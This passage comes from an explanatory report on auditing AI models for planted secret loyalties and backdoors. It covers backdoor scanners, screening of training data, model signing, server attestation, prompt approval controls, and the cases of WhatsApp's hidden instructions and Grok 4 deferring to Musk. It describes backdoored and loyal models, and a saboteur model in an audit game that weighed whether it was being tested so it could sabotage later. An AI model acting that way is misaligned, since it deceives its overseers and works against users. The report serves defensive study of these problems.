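The low detection rate at level 4 is per answer, and an audit consists of many answers. Asking the model directly was the most successful method, and it revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers from the 7B model and 3 of 30 from each of the others. An auditor who read all 30 answers from a model would have seen the evidence. But Lamerton and Roger already knew about the loyalty when they checked by hand which answers were real detections. A blind auditor would also have to rule out false confessions.

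Auditors did better when they were told the principal's name, but not when they were told only the activating situation. In a real investigation, auditors should therefore start by listing the people and organisations that would gain from a slant and could have influenced the training. At the bank, the list might include the directors, the fund managers and the model's supplier.

An auditor testing a name on the list needs other names for comparison. At level 5, Petri got loyal-looking behaviour from the altered 1.5B model in 40% of 20 conversations, and from the unaltered version in 70%. A small model may go along with an extreme request no matter who benefits. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the five methods on the 7B model with four other politicians' names. The true principal's name produced loyal behaviour in 18% of answers, compared with 4% to 8% for the other names.

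An auditor without a suspect could try many combinations of name and situation. Testing 50 names in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. The search would require about 19 times as many conversations as there were transcripts in Anthropic's January game, so a large developer could probably afford it for an important model, but few customers could.

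### Screening the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% altered conversations. The loyalty still activated in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations. Auditors who knew whom the model was loyal to detected the loyalty in no more than one answer in 30 with any method.

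The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each of the three data sets and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the conversations with the top rating had been altered.

| Share of altered data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, altered |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

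These counts are small, and the screener seems to have missed many altered conversations. With 12.5% of conversations altered, a sample of 100 should contain about 12, but only five got the top rating. The screener doesn't have to find them all, though, because one altered conversation is enough to start an investigation. If a company screened 100,000 conversations and the rates found with 3.125% altered still held, about 3,000 would get the top rating, and a third of those would be altered. Someone who read ten of the 3,000 at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one altered conversation.

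The altered conversations in this study encouraged political violence, so they are easy to recognise. Conversations that politely recommend one fund over another would look much more like ordinary data. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Screening also requires the data, which an outside auditor rarely has. An insider could delete the altered part after training. Before training starts, the company can guard against this by copying the data to storage that the training staff can't change.

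### Microsoft's scanner for open models

Someone who downloads an openly released model has the weights but usually not the training data, and may not have a trustworthy earlier version. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for this situation. It looks for backdoors with a fixed trigger and, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

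The scanner relies on three properties of backdoored models. They tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and often repeat those examples when given only the markers that normally come before a user's message. When a prompt contains the trigger, the rest of the prompt has little influence on the answer, which becomes much more predictable. Finally, part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

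A scan starts by generating 510 pieces of text from the model under different sampling settings. The software picks out fragments that keep recurring and scores each fragment x by placing it before a few ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

L_attn measures the model's attention to the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how unpredictable the answer is, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is present. γ, δ and ζ are the weights for the three parts. A real trigger should make all three parts small, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

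Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had built themselves. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six in which it made the model write insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence. A hub with hundreds of thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate before it could act on the scanner's alarms automatically.

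The claim that the scanner works without information about what the trigger does is only partly true. To find the backdoors in the second group, the researchers had to measure the security of the code the models wrote. If a backdoor slanted investment advice, the last step would need a way to measure that slant.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through an API. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends using it as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

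Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether backdoored models repeat their training examples, using their model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Its trigger is an attitude rather than a phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was not a full test, because they used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner. Still, the result suggests the scanner would get little useful text from a model with a narrow secret loyalty.

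In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test without clean copies. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for. Automated methods that adjust a prompt step by step found jailbreaks but never found the trigger.

A simpler method did better. The researchers tried each possible trigger from a list in about 150 prompts and ranked the triggers by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. An auditor can try every individual token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens already make 576 million ordered pairs. This method therefore can't find a long phrase unless someone guesses it.

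Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general. That is a useful warning sign even if the auditor never finds the trigger, but it wouldn't show who caused the weakness or whether it was deliberate.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer approach, which retrains a limited part of the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples. The hidden behaviour can then appear without its trigger, so auditors don't need to look for the trigger. The examples don't have to resemble the hidden behaviour closely. The method has worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

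### How closely test models resemble real tampering

All this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose. Researchers have no confirmed real case of a deliberately trained secret loyalty to compare these models with, so it is hard to say whether the detection rates overstate or understate how often audits would catch a real one.

The test models are probably too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for one narrow behaviour, which tends to leave stronger traces in the activations than varied training does. The saboteurs in Anthropic's January game also misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

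Other features may make the audits look less effective than they would be in practice. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved as intended in about 70% of prepared test conversations, but less reliably when Petri improvised. In the three models with diluted data, Petri activated the loyalty in only 3 of 300 conversations across the five levels, and an auditor can't observe a loyalty that doesn't activate. A more skilful insider might produce a loyalty that activates in a wider range of conversations, which would make it more useful to the principal but also easier to trigger in an audit.

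Auditors in a game also know that hidden behaviour is likely. In the January game, three of the five models were saboteurs, and every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour. A company that audits its own product expects to find nothing, so its staff may give up sooner or dismiss a strange answer as an ordinary fault. False alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms, because real tampering is presumably much rarer than hidden behaviour is in these games.

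A capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. In the January game, one saboteur considered, in reasoning the auditor could read, whether a request was real or a test, and whether refusing would earn it more freedom for later sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues recommend repeating the game with saboteurs that act more subtly, conceal their aims and notice when someone is testing them.

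## Signed models and attested servers

The copy of a model that passed an audit like those in the previous section may not be the one customers are using now. An operator can use signed records of the model's files to prove that the two copies are the same. This can be proved even to someone who doesn't trust the operator if the server's hardware also signs evidence of the software it is running.

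### From file hashes to a signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a specification for signing AI models. Sigstore, a project for signing software, developed the accompanying software with OpenSSF, the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and announced version 1.0 in *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

The software first hashes every file in the model's folder. It then writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The signer signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later edits a file, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest.

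The signature and manifest are stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the weights. According to OpenSSF, one signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers. A GGUF file contains its chat template, so signing the file also covers the template. The system prompt is usually stored elsewhere, so the signature covers it only if the operator adds it to the folder being signed. An adapter in another folder needs its own signature.

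Before loading the model, the operator recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The operator also has to check who signed, because a stranger can put a valid signature on an altered model. Sigstore's verification command therefore requires the operator to specify the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirmed it.

With Sigstore, a signer doesn't have to look after a secret key. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* lists other options the software accepts: ordinary keys, certificates and hardware devices that hold a key. A hardware device makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer it is plugged into may still be able to use the key.

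HiddenLayer reports that two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, are "actively adopting" the standard. That could mean anything from a trial to a signature on every model, and HiddenLayer has an interest in the standard's success. Anyone who downloads a model from either hub would still need to check whether it is signed.

### A public record of each signature

An intruder who steals a signing key or takes over a signer's login can produce valid signatures. A transparency log makes these signatures easier to discover. It is a public list that accepts new entries, but no one can remove or alter old ones unnoticed. Sigstore's log is called Rekor.

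Many of these logs use a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The person checking combines them with h₃ and should get the published root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For a million entries, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Observers can also save the root from time to time. If somebody later edits or deletes an old entry, the operator can't produce a valid proof that the new tree extends the saved one.

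Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's login to sign a new system prompt for the bank. The log entry would show the engineer's identity and the time. The bank could use a program to monitor the log for signatures made in its name, and ask the engineer about each one. If nobody monitors the log, the entry would help investigators only after something else raised suspicion. It also wouldn't show the added line, because the log holds hashes, not text.

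A signature also stays valid after the file it covers is retired. In July 2025, instructions that xAI had retired returned to Grok. If xAI had signed those instructions while they were in use, the signature would still have been valid when they returned. A signing system therefore needs expiry dates and a list of withdrawn files.

### What build provenance adds

A signature shows who approved a file, but not how it was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording which build system produced a file, from which source and with which settings. in-toto is a format for such records. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it.

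The post *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean on the signing project's discussion page, explains that the model signature, the SLSA record and the list of components can all be in-toto statements. A release system could then check all three against the same hash, which would prevent someone from attaching a good record to a different file.

A useful record for a model would include hashes of the starting weights and the training data, the version of the training code, and the identity of the training job. If an employee trained an adapter at home and copied it to the bank's server, the adapter would have no record from the bank's training system, so a rule requiring one would block it.

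The rule would not block an adapter that the official system had trained on altered data. The record would accurately list the altered data set, just as a record for the bad Amazon Q release would have listed Amazon's own repository. The record would still help investigators. If the employee replaced the altered data after training, the hash of the replacement would not match the one in the record. In Amazon's case, a record could have identified the exact commit.

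### How a phone checks a server

Signatures protect an operator that checks them. Customers can't see whether the operator checks them, and an administrator can alter the checking program, as with the manifest in DIB-Bench.

Attestation makes the first measurement in hardware. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a server. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists the properties a TEE needs: even the server's operating system can't read the protected memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and the hardware can produce a signed document that identifies the code it is running.

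Meta uses TEEs in Private Processing, its system for running WhatsApp's AI features on servers without giving Meta access to users' messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the system in detail.

When a server starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system, the startup settings and a small startup program to produce the launch digest. The startup program checks the remaining system files against an expected hash it contains before using them. Those files include software that checks the application, the models and the prompts against hashes in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet services company.

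When a phone connects, it sends a random number. The server creates a pair of encryption keys and asks the security processor for a signed report. The report contains the launch digest, the hash of the new public key, and the hash of a bundle that holds the phone's random number and the proofs from the log. The phone checks that

- AMD's root key, which is built into the WhatsApp app, leads to the key that signed the report;
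- the random number and the public key match those in this connection;
- the log's operator has signed the hash of each required part;
- no part has expired or appears on the list of withdrawn parts.

The phone sends the message only if every check passes, and it encrypts the message so that only the measured server can read it.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an early version of the system left it out. An attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its report and keys, then presented them from a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch.

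Private Processing first handled tasks such as summarising messages. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for whole conversations with Meta AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls it the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years.

### What Apple and Meta measure

Apple had announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match software in a public log. Apple also left out the remote login tools administrators normally use, and the servers can't load new code while running.

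Both companies designed their systems to keep users' data private. A slanted system prompt doesn't leak users' data, so neither company treated it as the main danger in its design. The table shows what each company says about the parts of its system that shape an answer.

| Part | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Measured and logged; Apple publishes the compiled programs | Measured and logged; Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers |
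| Weights | Protected against changes on the server; not among the items Apple promises to publish | Hash logged, contents private |
| Chat template | Not among the items Apple promises to publish | Not a separate category in the log |
| System prompt | Not among the items Apple promises to publish; the device sends a prompt with each request | Hash logged, contents private |
| Type of log | Append-only, with cryptographic protection against changes | A simple list that Cloudflare maintains and signs |

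Meta's arrangement lets outsiders learn that a system prompt changed and when, though not what it says. Someone with an exact copy of the prompt file could also hash it and look for a match among the logged hashes, which would settle doubts like those about the instructions users extracted from Grok. The chat template is probably packaged with the model or the application, and if so, editing it would change one of the logged hashes.

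The phone checks that the log contains the prompt's hash, but not whether the prompt has changed, because Meta has to be able to update it. An insider who adds a line through the normal release process will therefore get a valid proof for it. The log does make it harder to secretly give one user a different version, since every version needs an entry. Meta also sends requests through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address, so an insider would have trouble sending only an auditor's questions to a clean copy, a trick that defeats many tests of hosted models.

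Cloudflare's list isn't a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to rely more on Cloudflare not to rewrite it. The entries do have signed, consecutive numbers, which would help anyone who had kept copies spot a missing entry.

Apple's position on weights is less clear. It applies the same integrity protection to "all code and model assets", so if an employee edited the weights on one server, the server should reject them. But Apple promises to publish "the OS, applications, and all relevant executables", a list that doesn't include weights, templates or prompts.

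ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces the table of contents of Apple's security guide from July 2026. One entry mentions settings that can change while a server is running, and files sent from the cloud "to manage node behavior". An auditor should ask whether these files can include instructions for the model and, if so, whether each new version gets a log entry.

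Outside researchers have begun to check Apple's claims. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. Apple's published source code checks the signature on a token that authorises a device to use the service, but the live servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten. This fault doesn't affect the model's answers, but it shows why reading source code is a poor substitute for checking the programs in use. Apple publishes only part of its source code, and researchers can't rebuild its programs from source to confirm that the two match.

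Dittmar and colleagues also managed to send their own questions to Apple's model from a Mac with some of its security protections switched off. They found that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. Outsiders could use this access to run the statistical tests described earlier for hosted models and look for changes that Apple's log doesn't reveal.

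Other companies offer less to check. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Google's Private AI Compute is closed source, with no program to inspect, and that Anthropic has published a high-level design but no version that others can deploy. A bank that rents its model from such a company might not get attestation even if it asks for it.

### Where the forty-first line would be caught

Suppose the bank runs an openly released model on an attested server. The bank's signed manifest covers the weights, chat template, forty-line system prompt and output filter, and its phone app checks the server's report before sending a customer's question.

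If the product manager adds the forty-first line to the prompt file on the server, the hash no longer matches. The server continues to use the forty lines already in memory until it next starts, and then it does not load the changed file, so no customer receives a slanted answer.

An administrator with full control of the server might also remove the hash check. That would change the measured software, and therefore the launch digest, so customers' apps would stop connecting. The bank would probably hear about it within minutes.

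The line would get through if it reached the model from somewhere the manifest doesn't cover. For example, the manager might be able to edit a database from which the application assembles its prompts. The line could also be in a document that the assistant retrieves, or in the phone app, which would send it to the server with the customer's question. The server's report would be accurate in each case. Meta closes one such route by giving its list of trending topics, which its AI can draw on, a separate category in the log.

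A line signed by an authorised person would also get through. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), the security company NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's message summaries, concludes that users must trust Meta to control its signing keys tightly and not to put malicious behaviour in the parts it keeps private. The bank could require two people to sign each prompt, so that the manager would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

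If the bank's management approved the line, every check would pass. Attestation would then show customers only that the server was running the prompt the bank had chosen, including the preference for its own funds. A person would still have to read the instruction to decide whether it was fair. If the bank published the prompt, customers' apps could compare its hash with the one in the server's report. That comparison would also expose a published prompt that left something out, as xAI's did in July 2025.

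### Inputs that nobody measured

Attestation can only reveal changes to the parts of a server that it measures. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Private Processing before its launch, eight of them serious. In one case, the server read a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used that file to make the server load malicious code, and phones would still have received a valid report. The code could have copied messages and presumably also changed the model's instructions.

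Another problem was that the measurement didn't include the tables that tell an operating system which hardware is present, so someone who controlled the host machine could have described a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the settings file can contain and verifies the hardware tables during startup. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were minor, and Meta explained why it left them.

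Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that an attacker could have kept using an outdated server image with known flaws, because nothing checked the age of its proof. Meta fixed this by making proofs expire, after weeks for the server image and after months for models. Meta also publishes a new list of withdrawn parts every three hours, and phones reject a list more than 24 hours old. If Meta withdrew a bad prompt, a server could therefore hide the withdrawal for about a day at most.

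### Attacks on the hardware

The whole chain depends on keys inside the processor, and anyone who extracted one could sign a report for software that the server wasn't running. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers broke TEEs by inserting equipment into the connection between a server's processor and its memory. According to Trail of Bits, researchers have published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's protections.

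These attacks require physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders but not a data-centre technician. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks on Private Processing infeasible as long as the log includes the identity of each approved processor. Meta now logs those identities, so a phone should reject a report signed by a processor that somebody took apart at home. This doesn't help if an insider attacks an approved processor inside Meta's building.

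In 2026, Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the servers use Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation evidence must come from at least two independent manufacturers, so stealing one manufacturer's key would not be enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in these protections during a preview that summer.

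### What the checks cost

Hashing is fast. At one gigabyte a second, an operator can hash a 16-gigabyte model in 16 seconds and a forty-line prompt in a tiny fraction of a second. The operator needs to hash the weights only when loading them, not for every question.

Attestation costs more, but there are few measurements of how much. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) describes about six layers of encryption on the way to Apple's model but gives no figures for the added delay or expense. Mortensen, who is building a company that sells a similar service, also points out that engineers lose their usual debugging tools because they can't log in to the server or record users' requests. Billing is harder too, because the system is designed to prevent the company from linking a request to a customer.

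Expert review is another expense. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on one WhatsApp feature and found 21 problems, and Trail of Bits later found others. For the bank, signing the prompt and verifying it at every start would be a sensible first step, because it stops the product manager from tampering with the prompt at almost no cost. Attestation is worth the extra work if the bank also needs protection from its own administrators or has to convince customers who don't trust it.

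## Approval rules and published instructions

A signed system prompt protects the bank's customers only if the product manager can't sign a new one alone. The bank therefore has to decide who may write a change, who has to approve it and who keeps the record. These rules can stop employees and intruders from tampering with the prompt, but they can't stop the bank's management from approving an instruction without telling anyone outside the bank.

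### Four controls and the insiders they stop

Least privilege means giving people only the access their jobs require. Suppose 40 people can edit the bank's prompt, and each account has a 1% chance per year of misuse by its owner or an intruder. If these chances are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one account is misused in a year (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). With four editors, the chance falls to about 4%.

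With two-person approval, the system releases a change only after a second person agrees to it. An intruder would then need two of the four accounts. If accounts were misused independently, the chance that two or more would be misused in the same year would be about 0.06%. The real risk is higher, because someone who tricks one engineer out of a password can try the same trick on the others, and a busy colleague may approve a change without reading it.

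The system also has to reject any approval from the person who wrote the change, even if it comes from a second account. This safeguard is weak if the approver reports to the author, because few people like to refuse their boss.

The bank should log prompt changes on a separate system where prompt editors can add entries but not alter or delete them. The log preserves evidence of a change but doesn't block it. Editors who know that the entries are permanent have a reason not to tamper with the prompt.

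| Control | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Staff who don't need to edit the prompt, and anyone who steals their logins | The remaining editors |
| Approval by two people | One editor acting alone; an intruder with one account | Two people working together; an editor with a careless colleague |
| Separation of author and approver | An editor who would approve their own change | A manager whose subordinate approves it |
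| Log the author can't edit | Nobody directly, but it exposes an editor who would have deleted the evidence | An intruder whose edits appear under someone else's name |

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of controls from an American research organisation, recommends documenting and reviewing all changes to training data, model code and configurations. A system prompt is part of a product's configuration, so a bank that followed this advice would have reviewed the forty-first line. But software has to enforce the rule, because people can get around a review process, as somebody did at xAI in May 2025.

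A second approval takes time, which is a problem when a chatbot is posting abuse. The bank could let any editor on duty act alone to restore the last approved prompt or take the assistant offline, and still require a second approval for new text.

### Why theft gets more attention than tampering

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argue that AI companies and governments neglect integrity. Companies already have a strong reason to keep a service available, because they lose revenue when it goes down. Another RAND report provides a threat model and a set of defences for theft of model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering that defines security levels and gives concrete guidance.

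They consider four kinds of attacker. They judge nation-states the most likely to tamper with a model, and insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely. The fourth is an AI system that has developed goals of its own, though they think current models probably lack the ability to tamper. These categories overlap, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee.

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned about poisoned training data. An outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. Later stages of training mostly use private data, so tampering there usually requires an insider. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this private data less carefully than text from the internet.

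They leave out criminals who want money, reasoning that poisoning a leading model takes too much skill for too little profit. That is plausible for training data but doesn't apply to a deployed model's instructions. The bank's product manager had a sales target to meet and needed no technical skill to add a line to the instructions.

Banerjee and Aarne also treat a broad political slant as the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by asking many political questions, much as The New York Times did with Grok. A slant as narrow as the bank's is harder to find this way.

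Companies' public statements show a similar priority. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls meant mainly to prevent theft of its model weights, including two-person authorization for access to the weights and stricter change management. Public rules about who may edit a production prompt are harder to find. The plainest is xAI's promise, made after the May edit to Grok's prompt, to review prompt changes. The promise didn't specify who the reviewers would be or whether the rule applied to executives.

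### Executives as insiders

Banerjee and Aarne think that, among insiders, executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They compare this risk to Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which power was concentrated and accountability was weak.

The bank's chief executive could have the forty-first line added without editing the prompt herself, by asking the product manager to write it and a colleague to approve it. Every control in the table would work as designed, but the log would contain only the names of the product manager and the colleague.

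Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that junior engineers are also a risk, because they work directly with training data and weights and attract less notice than executives. But the bank can give an engineer less access or a stricter reviewer. Those measures depend on someone being able to refuse a request, and an executive may be able to replace that person.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, gives some evidence of how much power company leaders keep. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from being able to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Both points concern decisions about whole models, but leaders who can overrule reviewers on a model's release can presumably also overrule them on a one-sentence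 change to its prompt.

A company can make this harder by having approvers report to a different executive and by sending a copy of the log to its board or an outside auditor. Employees can also disclose what they know, if the company lets them. The index judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found it was undermined in practice, partly because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

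Prosecution is an uncertain deterrent. Banerjee and Aarne expect that an American prosecutor would charge most insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unless a foreign government was involved. To their knowledge, no court has decided whether that law covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them.

### WhatsApp's instructions about regulators

In October 2026, a fault in WhatsApp's website revealed instructions that the company had not meant the public to see. Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, noticed them on 8 October. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), by Redact's founder, reports 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of the 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre. The website sent this text with each page, but browsers didn't display it. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring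 regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the name of a nearby element in the page's code contained "LLM", short for large language model.

Most of the blocks were harmless. One of the exceptions was about people who had lost their phone or number and so couldn't delete their account from inside the app. The AI was to tell them that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The next instruction read: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

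The other exception applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It barred the AI from citing WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, and from referring to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". But it allowed the AI to suggest a qualified lawyer.

WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe, by contrast, tells users they can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right. According to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the right comes from Article 77 of the GDPR.

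WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, did not dispute that the text was its own. According to InternetUA, WIRED journalists confirmed that the instructions appeared in archived copies of the pages. WhatsApp spokesperson Joshua Breckman told WIRED that the instructions were meant only for the company's support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, since fixed. The company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

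This reason fits the instruction about lawyers fairly well, since a chatbot that misstates the law can do real harm. It doesn't fit the deletion page, because telling a locked-out user that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's privacy policy already includes that information. The bug let outsiders read the instructions, but it doesn't explain why somebody wrote them.

The instructions were in documents that the chatbot consulted, so nobody had to change the model's weights, and a hash check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. WhatsApp removed all 102 blocks between the evening of 15 October and the early hours of 18 October. They were public for at least a week, but outsiders don't know how long the chatbot had been using them.

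They also don't know how reliably the chatbot obeyed. Testers could have asked it about regulators while the text was in place and saved the answers. Other companies' AI assistants may have read the same text in the help pages on behalf of their users, and some may have obeyed it despite their instruction hierarchy.

### Reasons to keep instructions private

Operators have good reasons for not publishing everything their models read. The bank's prompt might list the signs of fraud that its assistant should report to staff, and a fraudster who read the list could avoid showing those signs. Competitors could copy a prompt that took months to write. Most of WhatsApp's hidden blocks were harmless, which suggests that private instructions are usually mundane.

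These reasons justify keeping the wording private, but not concealing a policy that works against the user. The bank could state beside the chat window that its assistant recommends the bank's own funds first, without revealing the rest of the prompt. WhatsApp could have stated that its chatbot doesn't discuss legal rights and linked to a list of regulators. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a loyalty that a company documents, but that a secret loyalty is designed to escape them.

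Confidential instructions also affect businesses that build on someone else's model. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through its API, without supplying one, and got the right answer. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. When he added his own instruction to speak French, the model still gave the date, in French. Another user extracted what seemed to be the hidden prompt, which set how long answers should be, though Willison couldn't confirm it. The text contained nothing sinister, but Willison wrote that, as a customer, he wanted to know everything that went into the model.

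A company can also show its instructions to an auditor or regulator in confidence, so someone independent can read them without fraudsters or competitors seeing them.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

Publishing the prompt doesn't reveal a slant that comes from somewhere else. In July 2025, days after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. When Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch found the same pattern on other controversial topics. These included abortion and free speech, according to The Decoder, which also reports that Grok didn't look up Musk's views for an uncontroversial question about the best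 type of mango.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict and told it to answer in one word. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it answered "Israel". Another user's Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison based on several searches.

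Willison thought a hidden instruction was unlikely, although it would be the simplest explanation. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to use sources representing all sides. The instructions for its search tool didn't mention him either. This is reasonable evidence against a hidden instruction, but it isn't proof, because xAI had left other instructions out of its published prompts that month.

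Willison guessed instead that the model had arrived at this behaviour on its own, by reasoning that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, so it should check his opinion when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder, a developer wrote in a comment in the prompt that the underlying model would be fixed, which suggests that xAI traced the behaviour to the weights.

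Alternatively, somebody may have trained Grok to defer to Musk. Nobody has published evidence of this, and The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* pointed out that xAI had released no system card, the technical description that usually comes with a new model. Testers could investigate by telling the same model that a different company had built it. If Willison's explanation is right, the model would look up that company's owner. If it kept searching for Musk, deliberate training would become more plausible, though the model might also have learned the habit by accident.

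Users caught this within days because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had learned Musk's positions in training, it could have given the same answers without searching.

### What published prompts cover

Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found no published system prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI does publish the instructions for Codex. In April 2026, these included an order never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

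| | Anthropic | xAI |
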